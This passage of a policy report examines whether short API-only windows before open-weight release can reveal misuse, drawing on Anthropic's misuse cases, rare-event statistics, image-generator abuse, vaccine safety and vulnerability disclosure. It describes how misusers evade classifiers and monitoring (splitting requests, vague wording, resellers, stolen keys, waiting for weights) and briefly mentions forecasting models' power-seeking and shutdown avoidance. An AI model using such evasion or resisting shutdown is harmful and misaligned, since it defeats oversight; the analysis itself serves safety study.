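|---|---|---|
| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group | Attacked further organisations with a victim's stolen API key | About three weeks |
| A French-speaking hacktivist | Attacked political organisations and media using stolen API keys | A month |
| A researcher on avian influenza | Exchanged thousands of messages about experiments | Several weeks |
| A customer of an account reseller | Drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses | About an hour |

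The hacktivist's campaign would have outlasted both Moonshot's 11-day delay and Mistral's 23-day one, and the grant application would have been finished before a person was likely to look at it. Even when monitoring works, the provider may not understand what it has seen until after the planned publication date.

Some of what Anthropic counts as misuse would also matter much less for a model with public weights. Anthropic's largest cases by volume involved distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to a distillation campaign by Alibaba. OpenAI has drawn attention to such copying since early 2025, and Google published a report tracking it in 2026. A developer about to give its model away has little reason to treat copying as a danger, so counting these cases would make publication look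 riskier than it is.

### What the biology cases are evidence of

Anthropic's 2026 report included five cases of work that could help someone develop biological weapons. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, no other company had publicly shared such evidence from its own platform. It did not claim that the people involved, who were working scientists, intended harm.

The classifier performed very differently across the five cases. It blocked the chikungunya application. The avian influenza researcher could get help only from Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weaker models, because stronger ones blocked the subject. Anthropic thought this help was mostly clerical. In the orthopoxvirus case, Claude Opus 5 helped with the entire application, including its central hypothesis and experimental design. The classifier allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

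The remaining cases involved venoms and toxins, and the classifier did not block most of the work. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from making known weapons, while these researchers were investigating new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic banned both accounts for using Claude from an unsupported region. A provider without regional restrictions might have taken no action.

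The cases in Anthropic's report are evidence of demand, because they show that scientists with links to state programmes will use false identities and intermediaries to reach a leading American model. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that the cases "provide evidence of capability", but Anthropic's report uses that phrase to describe laboratory evaluations. It seems reasonable to expect some of these scientists to use an equally capable open-weight model, which would be easier to get. However, five selected cases aren't enough to estimate how many would, or how much further they would get.

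### Refusals make a capable model look safe

Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report involved its Fable or Mythos models. That record is poor evidence of how safe these models, Anthropic's most capable, would be to publish, because Mythos isn't open to the general public and both have strong safeguards that wouldn't survive publication.

Safeguards also divert misuse to other models. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Z.ai tried to extract Fable's cyber skills, gave up, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's model because it considered their safeguards weaker. The platform used by the virologists likewise used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. A provider may see misuse fall after it tightens a filter, but the same people would have no need to switch models if they had the weights.

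This bias usually makes a model look safer than it will be. But if a provider counts attempts at misuse, the model can look more dangerous than it will be. The count includes blocked requests even if the model would have given a useless answer, and one person trying to get around a filter may submit the same request dozens of times.

A developer could correct for both errors by running blocked requests on an internal copy of the model with its refusals removed, then asking specialists to judge the answers. This would combine the malicious fine-tuning that OpenAI used on gpt-oss with real users' questions. But it couldn't reproduce the follow-up questions those users would have asked, and the developer would have to protect the resulting collection of dangerous answers. Letting suspicious conversations continue under observation would be more realistic, but might help an attacker.

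### Users who hide or wait

Anthropic considers openly malicious requests a sign that the user is not very sophisticated. A more careful user can split a project into requests that look harmless. One Russian procurement manager used Claude to help buy goods with military uses through intermediaries in China. Each request was for something routine, such as a price quote or a tender document, and the effort to evade export controls was apparent only from the whole sequence. In one of the toxin cases, the researcher told Claude to describe the substances vaguely in progress reports.

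A China-based studio that built more than 20 dating apps hid its fraud in a similar way. In two weeks of April 2026, its AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, many of whom thought they were talking to humans. Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic notes that the deception wasn't visible in any single exchange. Monitoring therefore finds careless misusers more easily than careful ones, which makes a model look safer than it is.

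An attacker can also avoid monitoring by waiting for the weights. Moonshot and Mistral both announced when they would release theirs, so anyone planning a serious attack could have stayed off the API until then. We don't know whether anyone did, because waiting leaves no record.

The main reply is that many attackers evidently don't wait. Even suspected state-backed groups have used Claude while Anthropic was monitoring it, presumably because it was better than any model they could download. This is good evidence that monitoring can catch capable attackers, but Claude's users had no date on which its weights would be published. If the same model will be available unmonitored in three weeks, an attacker loses much less by waiting.

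Some attackers already use both API and open-weight models. A Chinese defence researcher used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences, and connected it to another model running on an internal network. Anthropic could see the work that passed through Claude, but with suitable open weights the researcher could have done all of it privately.

A developer could keep the publication date secret to make waiting less attractive. Secrecy would weaken the public commitment to release the weights, and would probably have little effect if customers could guess the date from earlier releases.

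### What users would do if they could retrain the model

Users of an ordinary API can't retrain the model, so a period of API-only access makes it look safer than it will be once the weights are published. There are exceptions, since a provider may supply web search or other tools that some downloaders couldn't easily set up, but a capable attacker can usually add tools too.

Casper and colleagues discuss one remedy, a hosted fine-tuning service that accepts any training data. Companies normally try to keep harmful examples out of such services, which encourages malicious customers to disguise them. Reliably detecting disguised examples is an unsolved problem. Casper and colleagues argue that if a developer accepts any data, those customers have little or no reason to hide what they are doing.

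That argument seems too optimistic about the most dangerous customers. They would no longer have to get past a filter, but they would still worry about a provider that keeps records, closes accounts and contacts the authorities. If the provider promised not to, it would learn more, but it would also be knowingly serving criminals. An unrestricted service would probably reveal a lot about people who remove refusals for pornography, spam or ordinary fraud, and much less about someone planning an attack with biological weapons.

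The service would also create the dangerous variants it was meant to help detect. To limit the harm, the developer could train each variant a customer requests but test it before letting the customer use it. This would reveal what customers were trying to build and whether it worked, but it would slow down legitimate customers and wouldn't show what anyone did with the finished model.

Casper and colleagues also consider splitting a model between the user's computer and the provider's servers. Users could experiment with part of the weights, and the provider could still cut them off. However, attackers might reconstruct the missing part, and researchers don't yet know how difficult this would be for a large language model. The user's computer and the servers would also have to communicate throughout each answer, which would make the model slower and less attractive to the ordinary users an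 API window needs.

### Traffic that the provider can't see

Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider does not store what they send or receive. They may have good reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or medical information, but investigators can't read those conversations later.

The virology platform used such a service to conceal its content. Anthropic found evidence about the platform partly because the platform's developers also used Claude through accounts that left records. After the bans in May 2026, the platform's customers continued to reach Claude through partners that retained no data. Resellers and stolen API keys also make it hard for the provider to tell who is using the model. The reseller account in the orthopoxvirus case served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within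 days. The French-speaking hacktivist used stolen keys, so the hacktivist's requests were mixed with those of the keys' legitimate owners.

Missing traffic generally makes a model look safer, because the developer can't count the misuse in it. The error grows if the developer launches its preview through several cloud companies and receives full records from only some of them. But if the unseen customers are mostly respectable businesses, the model can look less safe than it is, because misuse makes up a larger share of the visible traffic than of the total.

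Anthropic favours keeping at least some data and checking users' accounts and institutions before giving them access to advanced biological capabilities. A developer could require data retention from everyone during a preview, which would fill one gap in the evidence. But companies with confidential work might wait to download the model instead, and the developer would have to protect the stored conversations from hackers.

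Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's, which would undermine a window's evidence more completely. In one instance, it says, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests over ten days. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, and outsiders can't easily verify the claim. Anthropic also doesn't link the practice specifically to Kimi K3's 11-day window, although it observed Moonshot's campaign between May and July 2026.

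If a provider did this during a window, its users and testers would be learning about someone else's model, and the model awaiting release could look safer or more dangerous than it was. A trusted institute could rule this out by running the weights itself before publication, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 after publication. The developer would have to trust the institute not to leak the weights.

### What happened when image generators became open

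The best comparison of closed and open misuse comes from image generators. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examines how people came to use them to make sexual images of real people without their consent, including images of children. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022 through a closed service. It had filtered explicit images from the training data and blocked explicit prompts and the names of celebrities. Other researchers still got some sexual content out of the model, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used it on a large scale to make such images of particular individuals.

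Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion that August, after a short beta test. The model's training data contained a substantial amount of pornography, and anyone who downloaded the model could switch off its safety filter. Communities devoted to non-consensual images formed within months, and at first they mainly targeted celebrities. In September, a technique called DreamBooth let users teach an image model a particular person's appearance from three to five photographs, which put almost anyone with pictures online at risk.

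Stable Diffusion's beta could hardly have revealed this form of abuse, because the abuse depended on retraining the model with a technique that came out after the weights did. The beta also reportedly included no attempt to test for non-consensual sexual images. Kamachee and colleagues emphasise that much of the later misuse came from altered versions of open models, which other people packaged into apps that required no technical skill.

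Comparing DALL-E 2 with Stable Diffusion doesn't show how much of the increase in misuse came from publishing the weights. They were different models with different training data, and there are no misuse figures from the Stable Diffusion beta to compare with those from later years. Reports involving generative AI to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, but these cover closed as well as open models and offences other than making images. The comparison does support the view that serious misuse of an open model can follow a period of little observed misuse of a closed one.

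Stable Diffusion 2.0 helps separate the effect of openness from other causes. Stability AI published its weights too, in November 2022, but only after removing adult content from the training data. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai, a site where people share image models and pictures, using three terms for sexual content. They found 128 results for the second generation and more than 179,000 for the first. Users also had other reasons to prefer one version, so the change in training data may not explain the whole difference. Still, someone who inspected the training data before release would probably have predicted this pattern better than someone who watched a few weeks of filtered API use.

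Developers of video generators have done little to find out what a period of API-only access would show. Kamachee and colleagues examined ten popular families of open-weight video models, and none had a technical report that mentioned staged deployment. Alibaba's Wan models accounted for 94% of the sexual videos they found on Civitai, but also for 91% of the other videos, so the 94% mostly reflects Wan's popularity. Wan's share of sexual content was more clearly out of proportion to its popularity on Reddit and in searches for altered models.

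Misuse can change quickly even when a model's weights stay private, as it did with xAI's Grok. In November 2025, Kamachee and colleagues found that Grok's video generator accounted for a smaller share of the sexual posts in their Reddit sample than of the other posts, although xAI had deliberately allowed sexual content. In late December, people began using Grok's image-editing feature to make sexual images of others without consent, and the feature produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour. The November finding concerned a different feature, so it was not a failed forecast, but a developer watching only the video generator would have had little warning of the later misuse.

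## How long must a window be to catch a rare catastrophe?

Attempts to cause a catastrophe are rare, so a closed deployment window of a few weeks would probably contain none, even if no attacker hid from the monitors or waited for the weights. A short calculation shows how little a developer can conclude from seeing none in that time.

### The chance of seeing a single attempt

Suppose people make serious attempts to use a model for a catastrophic attack at an average rate of r a year. The window lasts T years, and monitoring recognises a share s of the attempts, which is its detection sensitivity. On average, the developer will recognise r × s × T attempts during the window. Its chance of recognising at least one is

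1 − exp(−r·s·T)

where exp(−x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −x. The part after the minus sign is the chance of recognising none.

Nobody knows r for an attack that could kill thousands of people, but suppose it is 0.5, or one attempt every two years on average. If monitoring recognises half of all attempts and the window lasts three months, s is 0.5 and T is 0.25. The product of the three is 0.0625, which gives the developer about a 6% chance of detecting an attempt. For a 95% chance, the window would have to last 12 years, or six even with perfect monitoring.

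The formula assumes that the rate stays constant and that attempts are independent, meaning that one attempt does not change the likelihood of another. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) relies on a similar assumption when it multiplies a model's failure rate by the number of queries to predict how many failures will occur. It warns that this calculation does not model correlated or adversarial behaviour.

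Real attackers copy each other, which makes a quiet window more likely. Suppose attempts still average one every two years but come in groups of five, because someone shares a method and others try it. A group then appears only once a decade, and the chance of seeing anything in three months falls from 6% to about 2%. Monitoring may also miss several attackers at once if they all use the same trick to disguise their requests.

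A developer can partly make up for a short window by attracting more users, since r depends on how many would-be attackers use the model. This works well for ordinary fraud. It probably works less well for catastrophic attacks, because the number of terrorists on a platform doesn't grow in proportion to its total number of users.

### What a clean window rules out

Most short windows will therefore be clean whether or not the danger is real. If attempts occur at the rate in the example, a three-month window has a 94% chance of being clean. If nobody would ever make such an attempt, the window is certain to be clean, apart from false alarms. A clean window therefore multiplies the odds that the danger is real by 0.94, so someone who thought there was a 20% chance of it should lower that to 19%.

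A window with no catastrophes also puts an upper bound on their rate. If detection is perfect and catastrophes occur at a rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is exp(−r·T), which falls to 5% when r·T is about 3. So if a developer sees none in T years, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/T per year. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing none would be below 5%.

Doctors call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who reported new operations with no deaths or complications. If none of n patients suffers a particular complication, its risk could still be as high as 3/n. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without seeing a complication can't rule out that it affects one patient in a hundred.

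With imperfect detection, the bound rises to 3/(s·T). The table shows this bound for several windows, including those of Kimi K3 (11 days) and Mistral Large 4 (23 days).

| Length of clean window | Upper bound on attempts a year, perfect detection | Upper bound if monitoring recognises half | Chance of seeing an attempt in the example above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | About 100 | About 200 | 0.8% |
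| 23 days | About 48 | About 95 | 1.6% |
| 3 months | 12 | 24 | 6% |
| 1 year | 3 | 6 | 22% |
| 12 years | 0.25 | 0.5 | 95% |

These bounds are too loose to settle whether to publish a model. Suppose one serious attempt in 50 succeeds. A catastrophe would then happen about once a century at 0.5 attempts a year, and about once every four years at 12 attempts a year. A clean three-month window is compatible with both rates.

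The bound is deliberately pessimistic, so it shouldn't be treated as a best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should instead start from what they already know and update it, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". That seems right for AI misuse, because we have other evidence about how often people attempt mass murder with biological weapons. Given that evidence, nobody should conclude from three months with no observed attempts that there may well be 12 a year.

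But this objection makes the window matter less. Suppose a developer initially estimates 0.5 attempts a year, with a lot of uncertainty. If it can recognise half of all attempts and sees none in three months, a standard version of the calculation would reduce the estimate to about 0.47. Almost all of the developer's confidence would still come from what it believed before the window opened.

Seeing an attempt would be much more informative than seeing none. A 6% chance of discovering a serious attacker before publication could be worth having, but finding no attacker, as would happen the other 94% of the time, should not count as evidence that the model is safe.

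### When most alarms are false

The provider also has to distinguish real attempts from false alarms. Suppose one request in ten million is part of a real attempt to cause a catastrophe, and the provider's classifier flags 90% of such requests and 0.1% of harmless ones. In ten million requests, it would flag about 10,000 harmless ones and, on average, 0.9 real ones, so only about one flag in 11,000 would be correct.

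If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, 10,000 flags will take more than 800 hours, or about 21 working weeks for one person. A provider could hire more reviewers or examine only some of the flags. If it examines a random tenth of them, its chance of catching a real case falls from 90% to 9%, and even a perfect classifier would raise that only to 10%. Reviewers who have rejected thousands of flags in a row may also dismiss the real one.

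People often underestimate this problem because they judge a detector by its accuracy and forget how rare its target is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests how well language models predict unethical actions before they happen, tries to correct for this. It counts a monitor as informative if it catches at least three quarters of bad cases and at least 70% of its flags are right. However, it assumes that 8% of cases are bad. A monitor that barely met this standard would wrongly flag almost 3% of harmless cases. If only one request in ten million were bad, about one in 370,000 of its flags would be right.

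Providers can reduce false alarms by checking in stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a production system with a simple classifier as its first stage and a combination of classifiers as its second. If two stages each wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would flag only about ten harmless requests in ten million. But their mistakes are probably related, because if one classifier flags a vaccine researcher's question, the next is likely to flag it too.

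Providers can also combine evidence from a whole account, as Anthropic's investigators do, but a short window may not leave enough time for this.

### How drug regulators handle rare side effects

Medicine has a long history of harms too rare to appear in a short trial. In August 1998, for example, the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. The vaccine turned out to cause intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the intestine folds into another, in one or two of every 10,000 vaccinated infants.

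There was a hint of this in the trials before licensing, where five cases occurred among 10,054 infants who received a rotavirus vaccine and one among 4,633 who received a placebo. The difference was not statistically significant and could easily have been due to chance. At the rate investigators later found, a trial of that size would produce only one or two extra cases. By the rule of three, even zero cases among the vaccinated infants would have been consistent with a risk of about three in 10,000, which is higher than the real risk.

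The hint was still useful. The manufacturer listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and officials created a search term for it in the national system for reporting problems after vaccination, according to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*. By July 1999 the system had received 15 reports. These were ambiguous because CDC, the US public health agency, estimated in *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* that after about 1.5 million doses, 14 to 16 infants would have developed the condition within a week of a dose by chance alone. The reports were worrying mainly because doctors don't report every case.

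CDC therefore looked at two other sources. At a health system in California, infants vaccinated in the previous week had 5.7 times the usual risk of intussusception, but with so few cases the true figure could have been from 0.7 to 50. In Minnesota, the rate in the week after vaccination was similar to California's. None of the three sources was conclusive, but all suggested a higher risk after vaccination. CDC recommended suspending vaccination while it investigated. Two large investigations then established that the vaccine caused intussusception, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October 1999 (CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*).

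Later manufacturers had to run much bigger trials. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes the trial of about 70,000 infants that Merck designed for its vaccine RotaTeq. Researchers called or visited parents 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose and completed follow-up for more than 99.9% of the infants. Merck also set boundaries in advance for how many cases among vaccinated infants would justify stopping the trial. In simulations, a vaccine as risky as RotaShield crossed a boundary 85% to 91% of the time, while a vaccine that added no risk did so 6% of the time. *Safety and efficacy of an attenuated vaccine against severe rotavirus gastroenteritis* (2006) reported a trial of a rival vaccine, Rotarix, in 63,225 infants.

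Both vaccines passed, but even these trials were too small to detect a smaller risk. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* reports that studies after licensing found about one to six extra cases per 100,000 vaccinated infants in several countries. At that rate, the roughly 34,000 infants who received RotaTeq in its trial would have had at most about two extra cases. Heyse and colleagues had warned that a single study can never prove the absence of risk.

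Merck's task was also easier than a model developer's. Doctors can confirm intussusception with an X-ray, while a provider may never learn whether a suspicious user meant harm. Merck could compare vaccinated infants with a placebo group, and it didn't have to worry about subjects hiding their behavior until the trial ended, as malicious users can by waiting for the weights. Drug safety also relies on acting on problems found after release. CDC could suspend RotaShield after ten months of general use, but a developer can't withdraw published weights. A developer therefore has more reason than a drug company to want strong evidence before release, but a short API window provides much less of it than Merck's trial did.

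Drug regulators require the rule of three for side effects that did not appear in trials, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. A developer that reports seeing no catastrophic misuse could easily do the same and report the highest rate its monitoring could have missed, though it would first have to estimate what share of misuse it detects. According to *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, drug safety analysts sometimes multiply the cases they observe by up to ten to allow for under-reporting. Multiplying zero cases still gives zero, so a developer that observed none would have to correct the upper bound instead.

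### Counting precursors and failed attempts

If catastrophes are too rare to observe, a developer can count the more common events that lead to them. Before anyone uses a model to build a biological weapon, many people will presumably ask it suspicious questions, and some of them will try to get past its refusals. The developer could estimate how many people reach each stage and multiply by the chance that someone there goes on to the next.

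Estimating a small probability in stages is a sound method. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure how often prompts make models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. The method starts with random prompts, keeps the ones that produce the most extreme answers, generates similar prompts from these, and repeats. If one in ten prompts passes at each of four stages, the probability of passing all four is one in 10,000. The method produced estimates with as few as 200 evaluations, where direct sampling would often have found nothing.

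But they could generate as many prompts as they needed at every stage, while a developer can't generate more attackers. Suppose it sees 40 people ask for help with a dangerous pathogen during a three-month window, and two of them persist until they have detailed instructions. If one in a hundred people who get that far would attempt an attack, the rate is 0.08 attempts a year, and if one in ten would, it is 0.8. The developer hasn't observed that last step, so it can only guess which figure is closer.

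The method also assumes that serious attackers pass through the stages the developer is watching, and that the chance of moving from one stage to the next will stay the same once the weights are public. Neither assumption seems safe, because skilled attackers can disguise their requests, and someone who gives up after a refusal may try again with the weights.

Failed attempts have another weakness as evidence, because people who fail may be less capable than people who would succeed. Those attempts are still worth investigating. Officials couldn't establish a rate from the early cases in the RotaShield trials, but they learned what to look for. A developer could learn the same from precursors, and a serious failed attack might justify delaying publication even if nobody can estimate a probability from it.

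### Forecasting rare behaviour from test queries

A developer can also measure more precisely how likely the model is to comply with a dangerous request. A model that refuses a request once may comply if someone sends it again, because its answers vary at random. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a particular query produces a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability. A query with a probability of one in a thousand will look safe in most tests but will eventually produce the behaviour if enough people send it.

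Their method uses the ten test queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the score against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, suggests that these points should fall roughly on a straight line. Extending the line predicts the elicitation probability of the worst query in a much larger deployment.

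They tested the method on Claude models with machine-written requests for help in making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all their tests of this kind, 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped curve. These results are impressive for events that hadn't appeared in the sample, although a tenfold error is large if the forecast is near a threshold.

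Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the kind of probabilities that such forecasts need, matching direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and then correct for how much more likely it was to give each answer. Their results also show that testing a single answer to each query can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when they took its most likely answer to each, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when they sampled 10,000 answers per query.

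Forecasts like these assume test queries resemble what users will send later. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the model, and Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query could change its risk by several orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated by at most about three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion requests would require six.

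A more basic problem for open weights is that the misuse forecasts mostly measure how often refusal training fails. Even an accurate forecast that the preview will give dangerous help once in a million requests is almost useless for predicting how a copy without that training will behave. The method is more useful for behaviour that a downloader doesn't want to change. For example, Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down, which an ordinary business that downloads the model would want to know. Neither kind of forecast shows how many people will attempt an attack.

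### Pooling data across providers

If one company's window is too short, several companies could combine theirs. In the example at the start of this section, ten companies with three months each would together have about a 46% chance of seeing at least one attempt. They would need about 48 three-month windows to reach 95%.

That calculation assumes that each provider adds its own attackers. If ten companies serve the same small group of dangerous people, pooling their data doesn't make the group any larger. Pooling may still raise detection sensitivity, because someone who spreads a project across several models to avoid suspicion is easier to recognise when the providers compare their data. This is probably the better reason to share data about catastrophic misuse. To calculate a common rate, the providers would also have to agree on what counts as an attempt and avoid counting the same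 person twice.

The models must also be similar enough to combine. Years without a catastrophe from weak models are little evidence about a strong one, just as pooling RotaShield's record with a safe vaccine's would have diluted the evidence against RotaShield. Even a pooled sample can be too small. *Association Between Rotavirus Vaccination and Risk of Intussusception Among Neonates and Infants* combined 25 trials with 200,594 infants. Within 31 days of vaccination, there were 11 cases of intussusception in the vaccine groups and nine in the slightly smaller placebo groups. At one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants, the vaccines would have caused only about one to six cases in these trials, so the combined trials could easily have missed the effect.

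### What a short window can measure well

Common harms are easier to measure. If one request in 10,000 involves a kind of fraud that the developer can recognise, ten million requests will contain about 1,000 cases, and random variation would change that count by only about 6% either way. The developer could compare different kinds of misuse, see whether a new filter reduces them, and notice uses it hadn't expected, as OpenAI did with spam for medical products on GPT-3.

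As a rough guide, a developer needs about 100 recognised cases of a type of misuse to estimate its rate to within 20%. A 23-day window would be long enough if the monitoring recognised about 1,600 cases a year, and an 11-day window if it recognised about 3,300. Spam, sexual images, ordinary scams and attempts to get around refusals could all be that common on a large platform. A short window also works for measuring false alarms, since harmless requests are plentiful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports how often its classifiers refused requests in their first week of live use.

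Even somewhat less common misuse can produce a useful warning. A platform that banned accounts for malicious cyber activity at Anthropic's average rate of 16 a week would typically ban about 25 in 11 days, so 50 bans would be a clear sign that something had changed. A platform a tenth of the size would typically ban two or three, and five could easily happen by chance.

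## What do disclosure delays for software flaws teach?

A closed deployment window too short to reveal rare attacks may still give defenders time to prepare for them. Computer security has long used delays for this purpose. OpenAI and Thinking Machines have both compared early access to a model with the private warning that software makers get about flaws. This section considers how well that practice works and how far the comparison holds.

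### How the deadlines work

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder of a software flaw sends the maker a private technical report and says when the details will become public. The maker develops a fix in the meantime. If the deadline passes without one, the finder normally publishes anyway.

Keeping an unfixed flaw secret protects users only while no attacker knows about it. The *CERT Guide to CVD*, from CERT/CC, a US organisation that coordinates flaw reports, notes that people other than the maker can find flaws in a product. If an attacker finds the same flaw, users who haven't heard of it can't protect themselves, for example by switching off the affected feature. A maker without a deadline also has less reason to hurry, because customers can't complain about a flaw they don't know exists.

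In October 2000, CERT/CC adopted a 45-day deadline for publishing software flaws. Government Technology's *CERT Crafts New Policy for Publishing Software Flaws* described this as a balance between the public's right to know and the maker's right to fix the problem first. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets 45 days, but CERT/CC will negotiate. In unusual cases it may publish earlier, for example if attackers are already using the flaw, or later, for example if a fix requires changes to an established technical standard.

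Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing its details. It used to publish sooner if the maker fixed the flaw sooner. In 2020 it began waiting the full 90 days by default, and ITPro's *Google's Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* reports that it now aimed for more thorough fixes and wider installation as well as speed. In 2021 it added time for users to install the fix. If a maker fixes a flaw within the 90 days, Project Zero now publishes the details 30 days after the fix (Google Project Zero, 2019).

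Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced each report within about a week of sending it, naming the maker, the product and the deadline (Willis, 2025). It does this because fixes are often delayed between companies. When a phone contains another company's component and that company fixes a flaw, the phone's owner remains exposed until the phone maker passes on the fix. With early announcements, phone makers know to expect a fix. This trial policy was still running in November 2026, and Google has applied it to flaws found by Big Sleep, its AI system for finding them.

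Other changes respond more directly to AI. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (March 2026) keeps the 90-day deadline and allows 14 more days if the maker is close to a fix. Once a patch exists, Anthropic generally waits 45 days before publishing full technical details. Human researchers who found a few flaws a year had little need to promise a limit on their pace, but Anthropic promises to send flaws no faster than maintainers can handle them, and to try to agree on a pace before it sends a large number to any one project.

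### Do deadlines make companies fix flaws faster?

Around the start of 2020, Project Zero said that software makers met its 90-day deadline for 97.7% of the flaws it reported, according to Security Magazine. That figure doesn't show how many flaws they would have fixed in that time without a deadline.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) gives better evidence of an effect. The researchers used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website, to study how disclosure affected the speed of patching. Disclosure made companies 137% more likely to patch, and immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Companies also patched severe flaws faster, and they responded more slowly when CERT/CC wasn't handling the case. The researchers published a later version in a journal as *An Empirical Analysis of Software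 Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010).

These results measure how quickly companies release patches, not how safe their users are. Even if immediate publication brings a patch forward by 29 days, attackers know about the flaw the whole time users are waiting for it. A private deadline is meant to keep some of the pressure on companies without revealing the flaw to attackers.

Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute examined 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports their finding that publishing exploit code before a patch was available gave criminals a head start and did not make companies treat the problem as more urgent. This doesn't necessarily contradict Arora and colleagues, because exploit code is more useful to an attacker than a description of a flaw, and the sample left out flaws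 that companies fixed before anyone attacked. But the result is relevant to open weights, since publishing a model that can write exploits is closer to publishing exploit code than to publishing a warning.

Even a patch released promptly protects only the people who install it. TechRadar's *Google says it will start disclosing security issues much quicker than before* reports that Tim Willis of Project Zero made this point when he announced the 2025 trial. A patch can also increase the danger to everyone else, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. In TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*, Jim Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, says a patch gives an attacker "a complete blueprint" for an exploit. A model that writes exploits quickly would leave users less time to install the patch.

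### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic did something similar with a whole model. Claude Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws and write working exploits for them without human guidance. Anthropic kept the model from the public and, on 7 April, launched Project Glasswing to let selected organisations use it for defence. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks among the first partners.

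Project Glasswing began with about 50 partners. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic originally required partners to keep their findings confidential, but ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reported in May that it had dropped this condition.

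Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, an internet services company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla's figure is the most useful because it counts flaws that were fixed.

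Progress was slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. One flaw was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used the flaw to forge the certificate that identifies a bank's website. wolfSSL's maintainers patched it, but most of the flaws that Anthropic reported had no known patch by November, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), which also counts flaws found by other Claude models. The May counts of reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

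| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6% of those reported) | 629 (12%) |

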